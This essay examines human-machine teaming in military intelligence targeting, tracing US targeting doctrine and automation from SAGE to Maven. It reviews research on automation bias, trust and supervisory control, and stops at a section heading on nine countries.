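# Human-machine teaming in military intelligence: lessons from decades of automation in warfare

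## What is automated in military intelligence, and the terms used

Military intelligence means finding out what an opponent has, where it is and what it may do next, and telling commanders in time for them to use the information. Armed forces have automated parts of this work since the 1950s. The first machines combined radar echoes into aircraft tracks. Current ones pick out vehicles in drone video, sort intercepted messages and propose targets. People have remained involved throughout to check, correct and approve the results. *Human-machine teaming* is the current term for arranging work so that people and machines each do part of a shared task and adjust to one another.

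Much of what militaries know about human-machine teaming concerns targeting, which means choosing what to attack and with what. The subject is easiest to explain by following one possible target from the first sensor that detects it to the strike. The American procedure is the best example because the United States has published it in unusual detail.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose a warehouse outside a port may hold missile parts. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the US doctrine on targeting, lays out six phases for dealing with it, all of which use intelligence. The commander sets objectives, staffs develop and rank targets, planners match weapons to the targets, the commander decides, units carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

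Collection starts with a question, such as what is in a particular building. Collection managers, the staff who decide where to direct each sensor, turn the question into tasks for satellites, drones and listening stations. The sensors then gather far more data than anyone asked for.

The next step is *processing, exploitation and dissemination* (PED), which means turning raw sensor data into intelligence reports and sending them to those who need them. Analysts used to do most of this by eye and ear. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, computer-vision models now detect and track vehicles and structures, other software searches text for people, places and intentions, and vendors advertise large language models that draft the briefings. At the warehouse, a model might mark eleven trucks over four nights and label two of them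 as missile transporters. In *Artificial Intelligence and PED*, a US Air Force abstract, the ISR Research Task Force expressed the usual hope for such tools, that machines will take over the routine tasks that fill most of an analyst's time and the analyst will spend the hours saved on judgment. This was a forecast, and analysts could as easily spend those hours on more routine work.

*Sensor fusion* combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. The trucks, a radio intercept and a shipping record become a single labelled symbol on a map. This fused picture is easier to use than the separate reports, but harder to check. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a review of how people cope with networked warfare, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. In preliminary trials,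 military users found that the detailed display gave them too much work. The graphical one, backed by an algorithm that narrowed the options, didn't give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

Once the warehouse is on the map as a suspected depot, a targeting analyst opens an electronic folder on it. Building this file is called *target development*. The file records the building's identity, location and function, its importance to the enemy's wider system, the likely consequences of a strike, what is nearby, and eventually the exact aimpoints. Machines now do much of the clerical work. A web service assembles the folder on request from shared databases, and models estimate how damage to one system, such as the electrical grid, would affect another, such as fuel production.

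*Vetting* is a check on the accuracy of that file. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *Target Development Standards* (2016) assigns it to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (which handles intercepts). Each agency concurs, concurs with comments, does not concur, or abstains if it has no expertise or reporting on the target. It votes only on whether the description is accurate, and only from its own kind of intelligence. Whether an attack would be wise or lawful is considered later. The deadline is ten working days, or 48 hours if expedited, and a session should hold about 20 candidates. As an example of what vetting can catch, the imagery agency in one of the instruction's sample folders agrees with the description but asks that an "unidentified area" on the graphic be relabeled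 a "recreation area" and added to the notes on collateral damage.

In the procedure as written, people vet the targets and the database only stores their votes. Vetting is also optional. The 2018 doctrine reserves it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of being mischaracterised or of also having a civilian use, on the ground that vetting every target would overload the agencies. An agency's objection does not bind the commander.

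During validation, the next step, operations officers and a lawyer check whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Specialists use software models to work out which weapon would destroy the warehouse and what harm it might do to civilians nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that the decision whether to strike where civilians could die may not rest on a numerical estimate alone. The commander then approves, rejects or amends a ranked draft list, normally after a briefing. The warehouse appears as one line on that list, supported by a summary.

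All this is *deliberate* targeting. For a target that turns up during operations, staffs and crews use a shorter sequence, known as *dynamic* targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They must still positively identify the object, which they can do by sight, by its electronic emissions, or by *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio question-and-answer system that aircraft use to show they are friendly. Misidentification can lead to *fratricide*, an accidental attack on one's own or allied forces. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing nearly merge, and there is less time for coordination and approval.

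After the strike, analysts judge whether the weapon hit, how much damage it did, what else it damaged and whether to attack again. These judgments do not include an explicit check on whether the warehouse ever held missile parts, so an accurate strike on the wrong target can be counted as a success. The person writing the assessment may also have built the target folder. *Joint Targeting Analyst*, a US Defense Department job description, covers building target folders, presenting candidate targets for vetting and for the commander's approval, and writing the damage reports.

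### A short timeline

The first large automated system of this kind was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the US Air Force used from 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to IBM computers, which combined the echoes into tracks showing where each aircraft was. Operators selected tracks on a screen with a light gun, compared them with known flight plans to judge what each aircraft was, decided whether to attack it, and assigned interceptors.

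From 1967 the United States scattered acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos and used computers in Thailand to infer truck movements. In the 1980s the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems were more automated than SAGE because in some modes they could fire unless a person stopped them.

In the 2000s, drones such as the Predator sent home more video than human analysts could watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automate part of this work with computer vision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced harm.

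By 2026 the newest additions were language models and software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such agent and worries about who governs it. Meanwhile, older tools were merging. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs wrote that no single tool automated the whole targeting process. By September 2026 the Maven Smart System, the US military's software platform for fusing intelligence and managing targets, had over 100,000 users, according to an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

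### Terms

Writers disagree about how much "teaming" should cover. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American research institute, applies the term only where a feedback loop changes the behaviour of both the human and the machine. A drone that classifies targets qualifies because its operator may change plans in response to its output, whereas an artillery gun does not because it gives its crew no information of its own. The guide reserves "teaming" for physical tasks and calls joint mental work "human-machine collaboration".

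Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, apply "teaming" to both. They expect mutual adaptation and shared mental models, meaning that each side has a workable picture of the task and of the other's limits. Their broader use of the term suits intelligence, where nearly all the work is mental. But adaptation is a demanding condition. An image classifier that stays the same no matter how often analysts reject its labels does not meet it, and much of what is called teaming is arguably one of two older arrangements.

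In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and steps in when needed. Cummings and colleagues stress that the person interacts with the computer only intermittently. A *decision support system* is software that offers information or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Wood and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s, when they ran largely on hand-built decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class all targeting automation as decision support, and warn against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

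With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out, while with a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Cummings and colleagues call the first management by consent and the second management by exception. The difference can be small in practice. They say an operator has about 15 seconds to veto in Patriot's automatic mode, and requiring approval instead would hardly be a stronger check if the operator had the same 15 seconds and only the same screen to go on.

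*Automation bias* is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An *error of commission* is following a machine's wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts the label "missile transporter" for a vehicle that the image shows is a milk tanker. An *error of omission* is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as a clinic behind a warehouse. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite problem, rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment.

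*Calibrated trust* lies between automation bias and algorithm aversion. It is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand, which can matter more than the quality of the machine. Imagine a detector that flags 95 per cent of missile transporters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other trucks. In a missile brigade's vehicle park, where half the trucks are transporters, 95 per cent of its flags are right. At a commercial port, where one truck in 200 is a transporter, fewer than 9 per cent of the same detector's flags are right. An analyst who trusts its flags as much at the port as in the vehicle park shows automation bias. Distrusting them in the vehicle park because they are usually wrong at the port is algorithm aversion.

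The terms bias, aversion and calibration can be applied only if someone knows how accurate the machine is. The experimenter knows this in a laboratory, but in a war it may well be unknown. An observer can then see that analysts accept most of a machine's suggestions, but not whether they accept too many.

### Analyst, operator and commander

Debates about military AI tend to group three roles together as "the human". The *analyst* judges what is true. The *operator* runs a system, such as a radar console, a drone or a fusion program. The *commander* decides what to do and is responsible for the decision. An analyst can reasonably answer "probably", but a commander has to use that answer to make a yes-or-no decision. Because the roles differ, evidence that radar operators defer to their consoles does not by itself show how commanders treat a briefing.

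The roles also matter because errors pass from one to the next, and the uncertainty attached to them tends to get lost. Suppose the vision model labels two milk tankers as missile transporters. The analyst, who has hundreds of images to clear, accepts the label but writes "possible depot". The folder needs a code for the building's function, and it is hard to record "possible" in a code. The entry goes into a shared database replicated across hundreds of nodes, where a second analyst may mistake it for confirmation. One vetting agency looks at the same images and agrees, while the others have no reporting of their own and abstain. The lawyer correctly finds that a missile depot is a lawful target. The commander approves a line on a validated list, and the drone operator confirms that the building is at the given coordinates.

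Everyone has followed the procedure, but hardly anyone after the first analyst has examined the trucks closely. Omissions carry through the later steps too. If nobody records the clinic, it is left off the no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm is too low. The commander also influences what analysts find, because the commander's guidance in the first phase includes the criteria for identifying targets. If the command badly wants to find depots, analysts may identify sites as depots for that reason.

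Adding checks helps only to the extent that the checks are independent. If three reviewers each catch half of all wrong descriptions and work from separate evidence, one wrong description in eight gets through. If all three rely on the same database entry and miss the same errors, half get through.

### Seconds and years

The record of automation in warfare is uneven, and its best-documented cases come from air defence. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, there is wreckage and often a recording, the aircraft is soon identified, and an official inquiry usually follows. The crew has only seconds to act, and a handful of people in one place fill all three roles. Intelligence work runs over days or years, across several agencies and mostly in secret. An estimate of a country's missile programme can be wrong for a decade before anyone finds out, if anyone does.

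Air defence may still hold lessons for analysts, because even a long deadline can leave little time for each judgment. A reviewer with ten working days and 20 folders has half a day for each. With 2,000 folders, which software could plausibly produce, the same reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each. Tools that are supposed to produce new target options within seconds also reduce the time per judgment, unless the number of reviewers grows too.

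A lesson from one setting would therefore transfer to another only if people in both had similar time for each judgment and, probably more important, similar access to separate evidence. A radar crew may have little besides the display, while an analyst can often ask for another image or source. An analyst who cannot or does not seek further evidence gains little from having ten days to make a judgment.

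The machine's output should also be similar. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always hold for another, and a person has different things to check in a radar track, a label on a truck, a ranked list and a paragraph of fluent prose. Error rates and the rarity of what the machine is looking for also matter, as the trucks at the port show. Feedback matters because people can hardly calibrate their trust in a system if they never learn when it was wrong. Finally, the consequences of delay matter, since a ship's crew that hesitates may die, while an analyst who asks for another day usually risks missing an opportunity.

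## Theory: why people struggle to supervise automation

The theory of how people supervise machines developed mostly outside intelligence work, in chemical plants, cockpits and undersea robotics. Engineers there automated most of a job, left a person to do the rest, and found that the remaining work had become harder. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain why. These overlap considerably, and some predict much more than others about an analyst reviewing trucks that software has flagged.

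### Dividing the work

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, sums up the rule that engineers took from the list, which was to give each task to whichever does it better. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are the opposite. In intelligence, the rule would have a machine scan ten thousand images and an analyst work out why one of them shows a milk tanker parked at a missile site.

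Under the rule, performance should improve whenever a task moves to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. According to Hawley and colleagues, the rule worked reasonably well while machines were simple. In 1963, Jordan objected that people and machines mostly work on the same task together, so designers should ask how each can complement the other. In 1970, Alphonse Chapanis instead advised automating whatever a machine could do, partly because it's cheaper to make machines reliable than people.

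After automation, people are left with the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate. These tasks may add up to too much work or too little. They may also fail to form a coherent job, so that the person never understands how the whole process behaves. Hawley and colleagues cite the view that this incoherence is harder to notice than overload. They add that real projects seldom follow any theory of how to divide tasks between people and machines. Managers often decide what to automate before anyone has analysed the work, and some requirements alone determine the division, such as the rule that no computer may launch nuclear missiles without human consent.

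### Levels and stages

Many arrangements are possible between doing a task by hand and giving it up entirely. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a scale of ten for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table uses a later version of the scale and applies each level to the small step of recording the warehouse outside the port as a suspected depot in a target database.

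| Level | What the computer does | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The analyst finds the site and types the entry |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every building the trucks visited |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the three likeliest depots |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes the warehouse |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It makes the entry when the analyst clicks "accept" |
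| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It makes the entry after 30 seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It makes the entry and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It makes the entry and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It sends a notice only for entries it scores as important |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | It makes the entry, with no notice and no log |

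Level 5 corresponds to having a human in the loop, and level 6 to having a human on the loop. The scale describes who may act and who is told about it, but not what the person knows at the time. At level 5, one analyst may approve the entry after studying the trucks, while another may approve it after reading only the label "missile transporter".

A single number also poorly describes a system that automates some parts of a task heavily and others hardly at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided tasks into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each stage its own level of automation. At the warehouse, software might choose where the drone looks and label the trucks with almost no human involvement, then offer a shortlist of targets, and take no part in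 the strike. A defence ministry's promise that a person approves every strike covers only the last two stages. The first two could still be almost fully automated, and it was in those stages that the milk tankers were misidentified as missile transporters.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a guide for designers. As Hawley and colleagues report, a designer should choose the level of automation for each function by asking how reliable the automation is, how bad a failure would be, and how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. People should stay active in the process even if full automation would perform better in theory.

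The model implies that the same error rate does more damage at some stages than at others. A wrong recommendation might do more harm than a wrong label, because the label still leaves the analyst a decision to make. In intelligence, though, a wrong label could do more harm, because the people who decide may never see the trucks.

Levels and stages are still a good vocabulary for describing what a system does, but there is reason to doubt that they can predict how people will behave when they use it. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, and say that models from human factors research had "little utility" in predicting how well the operators performed.

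### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known treatment of the problem of leftover tasks. It concerns industrial plants where a computer runs the process while an operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. The designer of such a plant may think operators are unreliable and try to remove them, but still depends on them for every task the designer could not work out how to automate.

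Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Operators also tend to have to take over when a fault has made the process harder to control than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would lack those skills. For an analyst, the comparable skill might be telling a tanker from a transporter in a poor image, which people presumably learn by looking at many such images.

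An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that picture when the alarm sounds, and must either act on very little information or spend time catching up. An analyst who has watched one port for months may know that the dairy's trucks come every Thursday, but one who clears alerts from forty ports would have to think to check, and then look it up.

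Operators also cannot stay vigilant through effort alone. Bainbridge cites laboratory work from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

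Bainbridge's most far-reaching argument is that checking a computer's decisions is an "impossible task" for its operator. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, it is unclear why the operator should prevail, since the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough.

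That is too pessimistic for some intelligence work. Checking can be far easier than finding, and a person who could never search 10,000 images can still confirm that one of them contains a truck. The person may also have evidence that the machine never received, such as the dairy's delivery schedule. But the argument fully applies to a reviewer who sees only what the machine displays. It also applies to omissions, because a reviewer of alerts has nothing to check when the machine raises none.

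Bainbridge's remedies all add expense or reduce efficiency. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The computer could use methods and work at a pace that a person can follow, even where a faster method exists. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. She ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

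### What a review is worth

How much that matters for intelligence depends on how much time analysts actually have. Suppose a detector as accurate as the one at the port, right 95 per cent of the time on both targets and non-targets, examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. It raises 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so 16 per cent of its alerts are correct.

People then review the alerts and, on a generous assumption, pass all 95 true ones. If they stop 80 per cent of the false alerts, 99 still get through, and 49 per cent of the alerts they pass are correct. If they stop only 20 per cent, 396 get through, and 19 per cent of the alerts they pass are correct.

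Reviewing the alerts takes 29.5 hours, or nearly four eight-hour shifts, at three minutes each, and about 3 hours and 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. At either pace, the unit can truthfully report that a person approved every object it passed. Experiments are needed to establish whether reviewers with 20 seconds stop fewer false alerts. If the faster pace does cut the share they stop from 80 to 20 per cent, the unit saves about 26 hours but passes 297 more wrong objects.

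Checking the alerts, however carefully, would not reveal the five targets that the detector missed. Someone would have to review the 9,410 unflagged objects, which would take about 470 hours at three minutes each.

### Better machines and weaker supervision

An obvious answer is to build a better detector. One that was right 99 per cent of the time would raise 99 true alerts and 99 false ones, so half its alerts would be correct before anyone reviewed them. That is a slightly higher share than the weaker detector achieves with a careful three-minute review.

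Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that such improvements make people worse at supervising. Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, had earlier described the automation conundrum: the more a system does, and the more reliably it does it, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over. She cites a study that found 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. These accidents show that the problem is real, but the count doesn't include accidents that the same automation prevented.

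The conundrum can hold even as results improve. If the detector is right 99 per cent of the time, but its reviewers become so complacent that they stop only 20 per cent of false alerts, about 56 per cent of the alerts they pass are correct. The figure for the weaker detector with attentive reviewers is 49 per cent.

Suppose the enemy then brings in decoys and the detector's accuracy falls back to 95 per cent. Reviewers who have grown used to the better performance still stop only a fifth of the false alerts, and the share of alerts they pass that are correct drops to 19 per cent. Endsley calls this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, a term borrowed from the psychologist Christopher Wickens and based on the idea that taller trees fall harder. Automation improves results in routine situations but can make failures worse in unusual ones. War produces unusual situations, and opponents have good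 reason to create more of them.

Endsley adds difficulties that did not arise in the plants Bainbridge described. A system that has learned from data contains no rules for its users to read, and even its developers may not know which features of an image it depends on. If the developers retrain it, what users learned about its weaknesses may no longer hold. Endsley's analysis of 37 studies also found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they actually did, so they may not realise when they should look more closely.

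She also argues that people start from the machine's recommendation instead of forming their own view first and then comparing the two. They look for evidence for or against the recommendation, which tends to confirm it. Finally, fluent text hides the cues people normally use to judge information, including its source, its age and any conflict between reports. A sensor display can show a faint or broken track, but a written paragraph reads just as smoothly when its evidence is bad.

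One of her five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, rested largely on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and is now out of date. The other four each describe a problem that grows as the system becomes more capable or more natural to talk to, so they are more relevant to today's models than to the ones she was writing about.

### Trust

How closely reviewers check a machine's output depends partly on how much they trust the machine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it can have causes other than trust. An analyst may accept every alert because the shift ends in ten minutes, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of high trust.

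Their review covers cases where people relied on automation too much and cases where they relied on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its resolution and specificity as well as its overall level. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes substantially when the machine's ability does. An analyst's trust has poor resolution if it hardly changes when a detector's accuracy can range from 60 to 99 per cent. Trust has good *specificity* if it is placed in the right function at the right time. A vision model may be excellent on trucks and poor on buildings, or good in summer and bad in snow. The reviewers who went on passing alerts after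 the decoys arrived had trust that was well calibrated on average over the year but too high that day.

People base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information: what it has done so far (*performance*), how it works (*process*), and what its designers built it to do (*purpose*). Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. Reputation and gossip also affect trust, especially before a person has any experience with the machine.

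An intelligence unit may have little evidence of how well a system performs or how it works, because it often never learns whether a building was really a depot, and a neural network's process is hard to inspect. That leaves the system's stated purpose, the supplier's reputation, the commander's enthusiasm and what colleagues say as grounds for trust. If Lee and See are right, the unit's trust in the system could settle at almost any level and stay there for a long time, regardless of how accurate the system is.

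### Two reports from one source

Analysts usually guard against a doubtful report by looking for a second one. Extra reports, like extra reviewers, help only if they are independent. A calculation with odds shows how much they help.

Suppose that, before any reports arrive, the odds that the warehouse is a missile depot are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Then a report arrives identifying it as a depot. Such a report is four times as likely to appear if the building is a depot as if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies them by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

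If the second report copies the first, it would have appeared whether or not the building was a depot, so it leaves the odds unchanged and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Treating copies as independent evidence produces a larger error with each copy. Anyone who did this with three versions of one report would arrive at odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 per cent, when the evidence supports only 50 per cent.

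Copies can be hard to recognise because one agency may paraphrase another's report and give it a new date and reference number. Two reports can also share an error without either copying the other. Images from two different nights are separate evidence about the trucks, but if the same model labels both and mislabels milk tankers as transporters, the second label adds little.

A fused display makes all this harder to see. A user who sees a warehouse marked "depot, 80 per cent" cannot tell whether the figure is based on two sources or on one source counted twice. Endsley similarly argues that when AI merges material from many places, the reliability of the combined result is unknown, because parts of it may be accurate and parts not. A display could let users open the symbol and trace each report to its origin, but that helps only if the system recorded the origins and the user has time to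 look.

The same reasoning applies to human review, since an analyst's agreement with a machine is in effect a second report. That agreement may be strong evidence if the analyst examined the trucks before seeing the label. But if the analyst started from the label and looked for reasons to accept it, the multiplier shrinks towards one, even though the file records that a human confirmed the finding.

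### Teammates or tools

This section has so far described a person checking the machine from outside. Some researchers think this is the wrong starting point and that designers should aim for machines that behave like members of a team. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues write in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that such machines would "function less like tools and more like teammates".

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) bases its requirements for automation on what people need in order to act together. They must agree, usually without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to give warning if they are dropping out, which the paper calls a Basic Compact. Each must be able to predict what the other will do and redirect the other as conditions change. They must also maintain *common ground*, the knowledge and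 assumptions they share, and repair it when it starts to fail.

One of their examples comes from an army exercise. An important event appeared on the large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a certain staff officer had noticed it, so the commander telephoned to ask. The display showed everyone the same picture but gave no one a way to know who had seen what.

Ice on an aircraft's wing is another example. The autopilot corrects for the uneven lift and gives no sign of it, so the crew learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. They may then take over too late, or unprepared. A good human copilot would have mentioned much earlier that the aircraft was getting hard to hold level. Designers usually add an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late. Christoffersen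 and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the requirements to two: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

The objection is that the word "teammate" suggests more than any such machine delivers. People readily use their own thinking to predict a teammate's, but Klein and colleagues concede that this seldom works with machines. A colleague who identifies trucks well will probably also notice that one is delivering milk, but a vision model may not. Unlike a machine, a colleague also has a reputation to lose and can answer for a mistake. Lee and See note that people respond socially to computers, so calling a machine a teammate could encourage more trust than its record justifies. Endsley, who herself writes of human-AI teams, discourages even the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because they lead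 users to expect too much.

Supporters of the metaphor can reply that people also over-rely on machines they do not see as teammates. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* over-relied on a navigation set that hardly anyone would have thought of as a colleague. Thinking of a machine as a tool can also encourage designers to make it as unobtrusive as possible, which is how the autopilot came to conceal the ice. Klein and colleagues also limit the comparison with human teammates. They say that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other, and that a future agent might be a team member only as a young child or a novice can be.

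The critics can fairly reply that if "teaming" usefully means that a machine should show its status, accept redirection and signal when it is near its limits, designers can specify those functions directly. None of them requires a humanlike voice or a place on the staff list. Some habits of human teams may also be unnecessary here. For example, people take over work from tired teammates, but a program that sorts intercepts does not get tired.

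The two camps, then, want much the same things from design, and the theory of joint activity is valuable whatever the machine is called. The critics seem to have the better case about the word itself, at least in briefings and sales material. But their claim that the word produces misplaced trust is empirical, and a trial could test it by describing the same system differently to two groups.

### Predictions

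The theories lead to six predictions that evidence from experiments, investigations and wars could support or undermine.

1. Reviewers with less time per item will stop fewer of the machine's errors, and the loss will be greatest where they have no evidence apart from the machine's own display. If quick reviews catch as much as slow ones, the concern about pace is misplaced.
2. As machines become more reliable, people will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Total errors may still fall, so a study that reports only the total can't settle whether supervision has weakened.
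3. Wrong advice will do different amounts of harm depending on whether it arrives as a label, a ranking or a recommended action. Jamieson and Skraaning's experience suggests that any such pattern may be clear in simple experiments and disappear in realistic work.
4. People who once did the task by hand will supervise it better than people who have only ever supervised, and the difference will be largest when the machine fails in an unfamiliar way.
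5. Where users seldom learn whether the machine was right, their trust will follow its reputation and their superiors' attitude more closely than its accuracy. Both over-reliance and rejection should then occur, sometimes with the same system in different units.
6. Displays that reveal sources and limits will help people reject wrong advice while they go on accepting correct advice. If such displays merely make users more willing to accept whatever the machine proposes, then visibility is not the remedy that Endsley, Klein and their colleagues take it to be.

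## Experiments on how people use machine advice to identify targets

Experiments can test these predictions because the experimenter knows the right answer. The usual method is to show people a picture or a radar track with a machine's advice about what it is, make some of that advice wrong, and count how often people follow it. This method sacrifices a good deal of realism, since participants have mostly been students or members of the public and have had seconds rather than days to look at each object.

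### Information or recommendation

One early question was whether a machine should only identify a target or also recommend what to do about it. In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them in a simulated air defence task. Some participants saw the aid's identification of each aircraft, some saw a recommended action, and some saw both. All three kinds of help were useful when the aid was right. When it was wrong, people who had received only the identification did better than those who had received a recommendation.

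Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made a similar comparison in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants had to match friendly weapons to enemy targets. One version of the automated aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended what to do, in varying detail. The aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Correct advice made people faster. At 80 per cent reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came as a recommendation than as information, but at 60 per cent both kinds reduced accuracy.

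Recommendations seem to do this partly by leading people to consider fewer alternatives. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), describes a 1994 experiment in which an aid offered pilots a poor flight plan. Many of them explored fewer other routes than pilots who received no suggestion.

These results support the prediction that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong label. But in these experiments one person saw the raw data, received the machine's output and made the decision, while in a targeting staff the people who decide may never see the raw data. Giving people information instead of recommendations protects them from the machine's errors only if they can still see what the information is based on.

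### Hidden soldiers

The Army report also covers a series of experiments on whether people follow a machine too much or too little. One of them, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, had 91 college students look at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and judge whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. About half of the slides did. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second. A program that looked for suspicious contrasts then displayed "present" or "absent", and the students took as long as they liked to answer. They knew whether their version of the program was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

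The students' error rate was 27 per cent when the program was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right. The researchers calculated these rates from the students' confidence ratings, so they are not simple counts of wrong answers. The researchers concluded that over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, however accurate the program was.

Not all of the 27 per cent can be read as over-reliance, because some of the slides must have been so hard that a student would have got them wrong without help. The conclusion also depends on counting errors per opportunity, which matters because an accurate program gives its users far fewer wrong verdicts to follow than right ones to ignore. The table applies the two error rates to 10,000 slides, assuming that the rates hold at each level of accuracy.

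| Program's accuracy | Program's own errors | Student's errors where the program is wrong | Student's errors where the program is right | Student's total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 | 1,080 | 780 | 1,860 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 675 | 975 | 1,650 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 270 | 1,170 | 1,440 |

With the best program, the students make four fifths of their errors on slides that the program got right. They also make 44 per cent more errors than the program would have made alone, although they do much better than the two weaker programs. So a unit with a good machine could miss the larger part of its problem if it worries only about people following bad advice.

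In other experiments with the same slides, students recorded their own answer and their confidence in it before seeing the program's answer. After 200 slides, some learned how many errors they and the program had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten random slides. Among students who had learned that the program was far better than they were, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of participants said they chose their own answers because they trusted themselves more.

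Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, arguing that people rely on the machine's answer if they see it before committing to their own, but not if they see it after. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in that one measured answers on each slide and the other measured a single choice about all the slides together. A student could follow a program's advice on a slide they were unsure about and still refuse to stake the coupons on that program.

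People may also be slow to revise such choices. The report describes a simulated orange juice plant where participants could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, for two hours a day over three days. One subsystem failed periodically, but even after failures, participants rarely changed which subsystems they automated during a session. If analysts behave the same way, their reliance on a vision model would hardly change after it performed poorly for a week.

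These studies leave unclear whether greater accuracy makes people catch fewer errors. Rovira and colleagues found that wrong recommendations did more damage when the aid was usually right, as the theory predicts, but the slide experiment found that accuracy did not affect over-reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that this was because the students heard the accuracy figure only once, early on, and got no feedback after each slide to show them what it meant in practice.

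### Nine countries

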